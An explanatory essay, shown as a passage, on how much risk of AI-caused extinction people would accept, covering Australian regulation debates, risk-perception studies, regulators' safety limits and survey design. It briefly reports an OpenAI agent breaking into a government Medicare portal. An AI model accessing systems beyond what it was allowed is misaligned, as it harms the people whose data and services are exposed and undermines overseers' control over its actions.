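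His opponent is the Productivity Commission, which sent its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), to the Treasurer that December. The Commission fears that badly designed rules could stifle the development and use of AI. It wants the government to rely on existing laws and write technology-specific rules only as a last resort. For instance, discrimination law already forbids a bank's software from turning down customers because of their race, so a separate AI law would add paperwork but no protection. Where AI exposes a gap in an existing law, the Commission would first try to amend that law. It estimated that AI would add more than A$116 billion to Australian economic activity over a decade, and its commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could leave the country behind.

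The A$116 billion is what AI might add, not what regulation would cost, and nobody proposes to ban AI altogether. Existing law is also weakest against catastrophe, which worries Noetel most, because courts mostly deal with harm after it has happened. That works for a biased bank but not for a catastrophe. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because King's warning is about rules for the whole economy, while a safety test for the most advanced systems would apply to a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign.

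This points to a difficulty that Noetel doesn't address. Suppose that Australian rules cut the worldwide risk from AI by a thousandth and cost 1% of the A$116 billion. On the superforecasters' estimates, the rules would save about 44,000 expected lives, at roughly A$26,000 each. That would be very good value, but only about 150 of those lives would be Australian, at a cost of nearly A$8 million each. A government that counts only its own citizens might reasonably hesitate, though it might not if it hopes other countries will follow its example.

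Noetel and the Commission both claim that their approach would lead more people to use AI. Survey evidence favours Noetel. In research by the Tech Policy Design Institute, 70% of more than 2,300 Australians said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). But people often overstate what they would do, and the survey can't show whether companies would offer fewer products under those rules. Noetel attributes people's reluctance to use AI to the gap between expected and actual safety. This is doubtful, because the most common barrier in his own survey was privacy, and another 32% mentioned distrust of the companies. Neither has much to do with expert forecasts of catastrophe. Rules that reassured people about their data could increase the use of AI without changing the chance of extinction.

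For most of 2026 the government stayed close to the Commission's view. In May, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026), assistant minister Andrew Charlton said the government had not created a single AI regulator because the technology would be part of every area of the economy. It had set up an AI Safety Institute instead.

Then, in June, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator after all, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The plan includes mandatory reporting of breaches, which Noetel had asked for in January. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that companies would face "significant penalties".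 The government changed its mind in response to a real incident rather than a forecast that AI was 4,000 times too dangerous, much as aviation regulators have done after crashes.

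## How safe people have asked other technologies to be

Australians who refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI are asking for roughly what British regulators already require of industry. The Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and someone who lived with that risk for a century would have about a 1% chance of dying from it. Surveys since the 1970s have found that people want many familiar technologies to be safer, but usually by a few times rather than thousands.

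### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people accept by looking at what they already do. His method, known as revealed preference, assumes that society has found by trial and error roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of established activities. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, without the need for a survey.

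*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) reports Starr's finding that the public seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. By that ratio, a woman who would accept a 1% risk of death from something she chose, such as climbing a mountain, would accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk if somebody else imposed it on her for the same benefit. Starr also found that accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

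Otway and Cohen's reanalysis makes the figures look much less reliable. Starr based his line for involuntary risks on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best fit to the other three points had risk rising with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks. The two lines cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk depends on the benefit at which you compare them.

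Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, and Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold error in the benefit produces a 1,000-fold error in the risk. That is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

A more basic objection is that people can't accept a risk they don't know about. Someone who took up smoking in 1940 had not agreed to the chance of lung cancer. The method works even less well for extinction. A woman who gives up chatbots reduces her own chance of dying in a human extinction by practically nothing, so using AI every day doesn't show that she has accepted its dangers or what chance of extinction she would accept.

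### Asking people how much safer

In a 1978 study called *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues questioned 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the method and reports a close repeat of the study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online.

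Some participants rated how likely each activity was to kill people, and the others rated its benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 50 meant that a participant considered an activity five times as dangerous as the safest one. Both groups then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor its risk should change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where extra safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it, a trade-off that few polls about AI state so plainly.

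In 1978, participants judged that an activity should be safer in half of cases, that its risk was acceptable in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. In 2013, participants judged that an activity should be safer in only 26% of cases and that its risk was acceptable in 66%. Many of the activities had become safer by then. The League's members, surveyed in 1978, were also unusually concerned about the environment and may have had stricter standards than the 2013 participants.

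The table shows some of the 2013 results. A factor below 1 means that people thought the activity could acceptably be riskier. The two columns of factors come from people who had first judged risks and people who had first judged benefits.

| Activity | Perceived risk | Times safer (judged risks first) | Times safer (judged benefits first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
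| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Surgery | 45 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

These Americans would accept some risk, even from nuclear power. They also thought airlines were slightly safer than they had to be, so the Australians who expected AI to be as safe as aviation chose a stricter standard than these Americans set for aviation.

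I would not put much weight on any single row, though.

 

The two groups had only 33 and 42 members, and it is odd to want skiing made at least seven times safer while leaving handguns as they are. The wording may partly explain this. Participants read that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation, which gave opponents of gun control a reason to call the risk from handguns acceptable.

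The factors are also relative to the danger each person imagines. *Rating the Risks*, an earlier study of the same 30 activities, found that more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power if the following year were disastrous. The official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths. If someone expected 100,000 deaths and wanted nuclear power to be 2.7 times safer, their answers would imply that they accept about 37,000 deaths, though they would probably be horrified by that conclusion.

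### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff's team wanted to know why people fear some technologies so much more than others that kill as many. Participants rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed to the risk understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far personal skill can control it, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or have a gut feeling of dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

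Activities that scored high on one scale often scored high on several others, so the researchers could replace the nine scales with two factors. One, which later work called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. The other, dread risk, covers hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening. In 2013 it also included hazards that people can't control and, to a lesser extent, ones they don't choose. Together the two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

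Nuclear power and medical X-rays both involve radiation, but in 2013 nuclear power scored 5.28 for dread and X-rays scored 2.49. For the potential to kill many people at once, nuclear power scored 5.97 and X-rays 2.01. According to *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does, and X-rays as more risky.

Dread best predicted what people wanted done about a hazard. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that the more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. But people who want a bigger reduction in risk don't necessarily tolerate less of it. Someone who rates a hazard's risk at 200 and wants it ten times safer would accept a risk of 20, while someone who rates another hazard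 at 20 and wants it twice as safe would accept only 10.

The evidence is mixed on whether people tolerate less risk from hazards they dread. In 1978, dread and unfamiliarity helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. In 2013, people accepted less risk from less familiar hazards, but dread made no clear difference, and the two factors explained only about a fifth of the variation. Commercial aviation scored 6.00 for its potential to kill many people at once, slightly above nuclear power, but people were still happy with its safety. Its long record of safe flights seems to have reassured them.

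Extinction from AI has nearly every feature that these studies associate with alarm. Companies would impose it on people who had no say, no personal skill would protect anyone, and everybody would die. The risk is also new, and experts disagree about how extinction would happen. None of the nine scales measured irreversibility, but Slovic and colleagues found that hazards thought to threaten future generations also tended to seem catastrophic, and extinction would prevent future generations from existing. These features predict that people will judge the risk to be high and want it reduced. They are weaker grounds for predicting that people will tolerate less of it, and that prediction depends more on the risk's unfamiliarity than on dread.

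Nuclear power stood out as an unknown risk in 1978. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 activities on that measure, although it still evoked the most dread. People could likewise grow used to AI while remaining frightened of what it might do.

Surveys like these have their own weaknesses. The instructions described the task as "difficult, if not impossible". Critics such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that the approach ignores the social processes that lead a society to fear one danger and overlook another. Results also depend on who is surveyed. In *Rating the Risks*, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities, while members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth.

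Averages across hazards can also hide how individuals think. When Slovic and colleagues looked at 95 people's ratings of one hazard at a time, those who saw more risk still tended to want a larger reduction, but the average correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.81 across hazards. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.)

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AI, because software takes over a decision that a person used to make. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept a given frequency of traffic deaths, which varied between respondents. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers, so the researchers could compare the levels of risk at which the same share of people accepted each kind of car.

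Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for respondents to find them tolerable. The risk had to be about 100 times lower than the current risk on the roads for half of the respondents to find it broadly acceptable. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so the first standard would allow 240,000 to 300,000 deaths a year and the second about 12,000.

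Acceptance rose as the stated risk fell, so these respondents were paying attention to the numbers. SARA 2025 can't show whether Australians were doing the same, because everyone considered the same 1% chance. The two standards for self-driving cars also show that "acceptable" can be ambiguous, since a person who would tolerate one level of risk may be satisfied only by a level 20 times lower.

People who want self-driving cars to be four or five times as safe as human drivers may be thinking of their own risk rather than showing prejudice against machines. Most drivers think they are better than average. The average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver could put herself in more danger by switching to a car only slightly safer than average. This argument doesn't apply to extinction, because being careful wouldn't make a person any safer.

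### How regulators chose their numbers

In its guide to nuclear power stations, HSE set the highest tolerable yearly risk of death for one person at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, with a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. It considered a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Workers accept their risk in return for wages, whereas people who live beside a plant have it imposed on them. HSE's limit for the public was ten times stricter than its limit for workers, a much smaller difference than the factor of 1,000 that Starr put between voluntary and imposed risks.

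The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a much lower figure for harmful factory discharges, one extra death per million people over a lifetime of exposure. Econlib traces the figure to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a number that was essentially zero. It also points out that each of us has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in any given hour.

Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year gives each person the same yearly chance of dying from it. That makes it easy to convert each limit into a chance of extinction over 75 years.

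| Standard | Yearly risk to one person | Chance of extinction over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE upper limit, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% |
| HSE upper limit, public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% |
| Self-driving cars, tolerable | About 1 in 30,000 | 0.2–0.3% |
| HSE benchmark, new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | 0.075% |
| Self-driving cars, acceptable to half | About 1 in 670,000 | 0.011% |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 0.0075% |
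| US limit for factory discharges | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime | 0.0001% |

The strictest of these is close to the airline standard for AI. The public limit of 0.75% is close to the 1% that half of the Australians refused. HSE would not have called even 0.75% acceptable, because it is only the most that can be tolerated.

### When everyone dies at once

These conversions treat a death in an extinction like any other death. Even for industrial accidents, regulators treat deaths that happen together differently from deaths that happen separately. Imagine two factories, each with 10,000 neighbours who face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. The first kills about one neighbour a year. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills all of them. Both factories would pass or fail the same limit on individual risk, although an accident at the second would wipe out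 a town.

HSE added a separate test for such accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under this test, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this kind of limit to larger accidents by reducing the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. The second factory would then be allowed one accident in a million years, so its risk would be 100 times too high.

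For 8 billion deaths, the same rule would permit one extinction in 800 billion years, or a chance of about 1 in 11 billion over 75 years. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 at more than 400,000 times that. HSE did not intend its test for harm on this scale. It wrote the test for one site among many, whose benefits are small compared with those of a technology that the whole world might use.

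The result also depends on how much worse it is to lose many people at once than separately. Some analysts measure the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as *N* raised to a power, α. If α is 1, one accident that kills 50 people is as bad as 50 accidents that kill one person each. If α is 1.2, the single accident is about twice as bad as the 50 separate ones, and a regulator could reasonably ignore the difference. With the same α, extinction is about 96 times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, and with an α of 2 it is 8 billion times as bad. The choice of α therefore matters far more for extinction than for a factory accident, and no industrial accident can show which value is right.

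Slovic and colleagues doubted that any formula based on the number of deaths could predict how society reacts to an accident. They asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. The women based their ratings of suffering on how many people died, but how much they would worry and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another accident depended on what it revealed about the danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, whereas a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car suggests that every car of that model may be dangerous. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the industry.

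In a second study, 78 students rated how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. Their ratings were highest for hazards that were both dreaded and poorly understood, such as nuclear reactors and genetic engineering. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal fits this pattern because it did little direct harm but led to plans for a regulator.

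## Whether people can give a meaningful answer about tiny chances

If governments applied the safety standards of other technologies to extinction, they would allow a chance of between 0.0001% and 7.2% over 75 years. A survey can show where the public stands in that range only if people treat one in a thousand and one in a million as different amounts. If they don't, an answer of "zero" or "one in a million" may express disapproval of AI more than a limit on risk. The evidence mostly supports this doubt about survey answers when people have to come up with a number themselves. The doubt is weaker when they choose between risks that a pollster has stated.

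### Percentages, sliders and "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The institute then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to estimate the chances again by completing the phrase "1 in X". In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at the institute, gives the new medians as 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which lowered the AI estimate by a factor of 600,000.

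Either the new format or the examples could have caused the drop, because the institute changed both at once. The lower answers also aren't obviously better. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from non-human causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for all causes is about 650 times lower.

In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger thinks these people may have been badly calibrated, or may have been "just trying to tell you" that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, the number they gave depended on where the list stopped. Someone asked for the highest chance of extinction she would accept might likewise choose the lowest option to mean "as little as possible". She would then appear to accept a thousand times more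 risk if the lowest option were 1 in 1,000 than if it were 1 in a million.

People can also give a high number when they mean a low one. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

A slider from 0 to 100% makes very small answers almost impossible to record. If the slider is 10 centimetres long, a 1% chance is one millimetre from the zero end and a 0.01% chance is a hundredth of a millimetre from it. If it moves in whole percentages, anyone who would accept 0.01% must choose either 0 or 1%, which is 100 times too high. A designer could make each centimetre stand for a factor of ten, so that the slider ran from 100% down to 1 in 10 billion. But then a careless respondent who left the marker in the middle would be recorded as accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of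 extinction, instead of 50% on the ordinary slider.

Noetel wrote in an online discussion of the 2024 edition of SARA that he didn't think most people, himself included, were good at calibrating probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. All three probabilities he later reported from SARA 2025 (0.5%, 1% and 5%) lie in that range. But calibration is about estimating how likely something is, and SARA told people the chance, so his doubt counts more against polls that ask people to estimate it. It still matters for polls about what risk people would accept, because someone who can't feel the difference between 0.01% and 1% might refuse both.

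Asking people to estimate a risk as a percentage but to state the risk they would accept as "1 in X" could create a huge gap between the two answers just because the formats differ. Suppose a man tells one pollster that the chance of extinction from AI is 2%, and tells another that the most he would accept is 1 in a million. He seems to believe the risk is 20,000 times what he would accept. If the first pollster had also used "1 in X", the man might have put the chance at 1 in 30 million, which is well within his limit.

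Familiar examples can help people as well as mislead them. When Karger asked his interviewer how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but researchers can repeat the exercise with many people and see which format produces the most accurate answers. A tolerated probability has no true figure to compare it with, so researchers can only check whether a person's answers are consistent.

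### When only zero will do

An answer of zero raises a separate problem, because some people value eliminating a risk more than the reduction in harm justifies. The standard evidence for this zero-risk bias comes from a postal survey by Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993). *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* reports replies from more than 400 people, drawn from American legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, economists, environmentalists and hazardous waste specialists. One question described two cities where leaking landfills cause 8 cases of cancer a year in one and 4 in the other. Respondents ranked three plans for spending a limited budget.

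| Plan | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both partly | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city completely | 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 5 |

The complete clean-up prevents the fewest cases, so it should be ranked last. But 42% of respondents ranked it higher, and 11% ranked it first. Economists and waste specialists made this mistake least often.

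The 42% probably overstates the bias. If everyone had ranked the plans at random, two-thirds would have put the complete clean-up first or second, so some of the 42% may have been careless. Half of the respondents saw a version in which all three plans prevented six cases, and only 18% of them put the complete clean-up first. Later experiments found the bias more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones, and people who showed it in one task didn't reliably show it in another. A question about a 1% chance of extinction is very abstract, so the bias could well affect the answers, but a particular respondent may not have it.

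Zero-risk bias may explain some of the refusals to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in SARA 2025, since refusing may have felt like choosing complete safety. But it can't explain why 80% supported a ten-year delay, because the delay still left a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

Some people answer zero as a protest. A father asked what chance of his daughter's death he would accept for a million dollars will probably say none, although he takes a small risk with her life for much less when he drives her to school every morning. He understands probability but objects to the exchange, or to being the kind of parent who would name a price. People may say zero about extinction for the same reason, or because they think no company has the right to gamble with other people's lives.

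A pollster could find out what people mean by an answer of zero by asking whether they would accept AI that made human extinction less likely overall. Suppose that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction this century but remove 0.5 points by preventing pandemics. A respondent who had said zero but accepts this AI must have meant that she wouldn't take the risk for money or convenience. If she still refuses, she cares about who causes the danger as well as how large it is.

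### Losing everyone or losing most people

The chance of extinction people will tolerate also depends on how bad they think extinction would be. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether things get worse by more between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying.

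With 8 billion people alive, going from no deaths to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths, and going from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths will say the first step is worse. To call the second step worse, a person must think that losing humanity's whole future matters more than another 4.8 billion deaths. The researchers described people who gave that answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

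Randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of the three outcomes. The plain version only listed them. Another added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In a third, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what share of the people who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

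| Sample | Plain version | Reminder of the long-term future | Promise of a utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 people in Britain | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 people in the United States | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

Adding a few sentences about the future doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, in both Britain and the United States. Results from two other versions suggest why so few people had thought about the future unprompted. In the British sample, 44% found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and 47% did when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues conclude that sympathy for the people who die draws attention away from what happens afterwards. The American results support this less clearly, since the infertility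 version raised the share only from 19% to 29%, a difference that chance could explain.

The reminder may have worked partly because people could guess the desired answer from it. They were told what to think about, and then that extinction leaves no future. But participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, whichever version they read. The researchers suggest that many of the answers given without the reminder are not people's considered views.

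This is a serious problem for tolerance surveys. A person who has just realised that extinction would also end everything humanity might have done later has a reason to accept only a lower chance of it. A poll that doesn't remind people of this could make the public look more tolerant than it would be after some thought. Describing a utopia could raise or lower the chance people accept. In this experiment, survivors got the utopia whether or not there had been a catastrophe, so it only made extinction a greater loss. In a question about AI, the utopia would usually be the reward for accepting the risk, which could lead people to accept a higher chance.

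*Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that arguments barely changed how people ranked preventing extinction against other priorities. Both findings can be right, because someone may come to see extinction as far worse than losing 80% of humanity and still want the government to fix the hospitals first.

### Dividing money among threats

Even people who know what they value can make mistakes when they combine several probabilities. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants had $100 million to divide among three independent threats. For each threat, they saw the current chance of disaster and how much that chance would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Their goal was to maximise humanity's chance of surviving all three.

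Any one disaster would be enough to end humanity, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each threat. As a result, a small increase in the chance of surviving one threat can help more than a much larger increase for another. The researchers give an example with two threats, which humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40% = 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 4% × 80% = 3.2%, although that increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

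The best strategy is to spend first on the threat with the lowest ratio of the current chance of survival to the amount the full budget would add to that chance. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, and spending $100 million on either would add 40 percentage points. The ratios are then 4/40 = 0.1 and 40/40 = 1. Spending the full budget on a threat would raise its ratio by 1, so spending $90 million on the first threat makes the ratios equal. The last $10 million should be split equally. With $95 million for the first threat and $5 million for the second, humanity has a 42% chance of surviving each and a 17.6% chance of surviving both. Spending $50 million on each gives chances of 24% and 60%, or 14.4% overall.

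Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. On the researchers' measure of evenness, which runs from 0 when one threat gets everything to about 1.10 when all three get the same, the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants did no better when the threats were described by the chance of survival instead of the chance of disaster, or when they were told how many times the full budget would multiply their chance of surviving each threat. The last version confused people, and 59% failed a test question, compared with about a third in the other versions. The 2,072 participants all passed that question, so the general public would probably have done worse.

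The mistake matters less for the small risks in polls about AI. The experiment used chances of survival between 1% and 99%, and when the dangers are large, adding them can give a very different result from multiplying the chances of survival. If humanity faces a 1% danger and a separate 2% danger, its chance of surviving both is 99% × 98% = 97.02%, while someone who adds the dangers gets 97%.

Elga and colleagues recommend showing people complete plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to combine the parts. A poll could follow this advice by giving the total chance of human extinction this century with and without AI. Respondents would then not have to guess which other dangers AI might reduce or make worse.

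### What an imprecise answer can still show

Imprecise answers about risk may still be useful for comparison, just as a person who can't tell whether a suitcase weighs 14 or 18 kilograms can usually tell which of two suitcases is heavier. Suppose one group would accept a median extinction risk of 0.1% for a cure for cancer, and another would accept 0.001% for cheaper software. Both figures may be unreliable as limits, but if the groups answered in the same format, the difference would still be good evidence that people would risk more for the cure.

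The money experiment gives this reply some support. Participants correctly spent more on the threats that money would reduce most, and the correlation between their average allocations and the best allocations was 0.74 in the original version and 0.52 in the two later versions. They ranked the threats moderately well but got the amounts wrong. In Liu, Yang and Xu's experiment on self-driving cars, people were also more willing to accept a risk of traffic deaths when the stated risk was lower.

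Asking more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the distortion caused by the format. Individual mistakes can average out in a large sample when some people answer too high and others too low, but the change to "1 in X" moved the median of a whole sample by a factor of 600,000.

Choosing between two stated risks takes less skill with numbers than naming one. To support the ten-year delay in SARA, a respondent only had to know that 0.5% is lower than 5% and decide whether the improvement was worth the wait. But whether it is worth the wait depends on the size of the improvement. If 80% would also wait ten years to cut the chance from 5% to 4.9%, they are just choosing the lower number, and their support shows that they prefer safety but not how much they would give up for it.

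Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk. This is better evidence than if half of them had written "1%" in a box, because they were all responding to the same figure. It is still unclear whether a different figure would have changed their answers, but another survey could test this.

### Checks for a better survey

The most useful check is to give each of four groups a different chance of extinction: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 45% in one group to 55% in another, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in total. An ordinary poll can easily include that many, but detecting smaller differences would require more people.

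Asking each person about more than one of these figures would also help. Anyone who accepts a 1% risk but refuses 0.1% on the same terms has made a mistake, and counting such answers would show how much of the result is noise. The starting figure needs to vary between people, because 1% may look small after a question about 10% and large after one about 0.01%.

Pollsters should also split the sample between wordings that mean the same thing. One group could read "a 1% chance", another "a 1 in 100 chance", and a third a risk equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. People often pay more attention to the number of victims than to the size of the group they come from, so the last version might lead many more people to refuse the risk. If it did, reports would have to give the question's wording with any headline figure. Another split could test whether a reminder about humanity's long-term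 future changes how much risk people accept.

Comparing an unfamiliar percentage to a familiar hazard can make it more meaningful. For example, an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is roughly 1%. The choice of examples may have affected answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so a list of comparisons should include events both more and less likely than the stated risk, and different groups of respondents should see different lists. The hazards should also vary in how much dread they evoke, so that people aren't reacting only to the thought of a plane crash or a nuclear accident.

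Asking the same people again after a few weeks would show whether they have a stable view. If a third of those who refused the 1% risk accepted it the second time, without learning anything new, many of them were guessing the first time. If they changed their answers after hearing arguments, that would instead be a reason to let people deliberate before they answer. In a deliberative survey, a representative group spends a day or more questioning experts who disagree, then answers in private.

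Deliberation may not lead people to agree. During the 2022 tournament, months of debate lowered the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours. The experts' final estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about how much risk to accept could be even harder to resolve, because it involves values as well as facts. But a limit that people still held after hearing the best case against it would deserve more weight than one they had chosen in a few seconds.

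Existing surveys about AI have used most of these checks, but rarely on tolerance.

| Check | Where researchers have used it | What the answers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Different wordings | Grace and colleagues; AI Policy Institute | Perceived probability; support for a ban |
| Different number formats | Forecasting Research Institute | Perceived probability |
| Several stated chances of extinction from AI | None known | – |
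| Comparison hazard | SARA 2025 | How safe people expect AI to be |
| Repeated questioning | Kestin and Soares, before and after a talk | Perceived probability |
| Deliberation | The 2022 forecasting tournament | Perceived probability among experts and superforecasters |

SARA 2025 examined risk tolerance most thoroughly. The University of Queensland used commercial aviation as a comparison hazard and varied the length of the delay. But in UQ News (2026), Noetel gives only one probability for the question about accepting a risk. Asking half of a new sample the same question with 0.01% would be a cheap way to learn whether Australians were refusing the original probability or any risk at all.

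## What economic models say a person should accept

Economists can calculate an acceptable chance of extinction without surveying people. They assume how much people value extra income and extra years of life, then work out the highest risk worth taking for a given benefit. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%. That range is too wide to establish whether the half of Australians who refused a 1% risk in SARA 2025 were wrong, but the models help identify the assumptions under which refusing would be sensible.

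### The highest risk worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a standard American estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that person might have left, this is $250,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year, a ratio called *v* here.

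Suppose that AI would add *g* to the value of each year of life, in the same units, but has a chance *p* of killing everyone. If death counts as zero, a person breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(*v* + *g*) = *v*, so *p* = *g*/(*v* + *g*).

*g* is hard to choose because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year then adds as much wellbeing as going from $80,000 to $160,000. If AI makes people 55 times richer, *g* is the natural logarithm of 55, or about 4, and the highest acceptable risk is 4/10, or 40%.

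Curvature measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing levels off. Becoming 55 times richer is then worth 1 − 1/55, or about 0.98, years of consumption, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.98/6.98, or about 14%. Unlimited wealth would raise this limit only to 1/7, or 14.3%.

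The 40% and 14% are illustrations, not Jones's results. They are calculated for an average American, on the assumptions that the whole gain arrives at once and that consumption would never grow without AI. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from such a gamble. With a curvature of 2, somebody who consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited wealth, and somebody who consumes twice the average only 7%.

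### Jones's own thresholds

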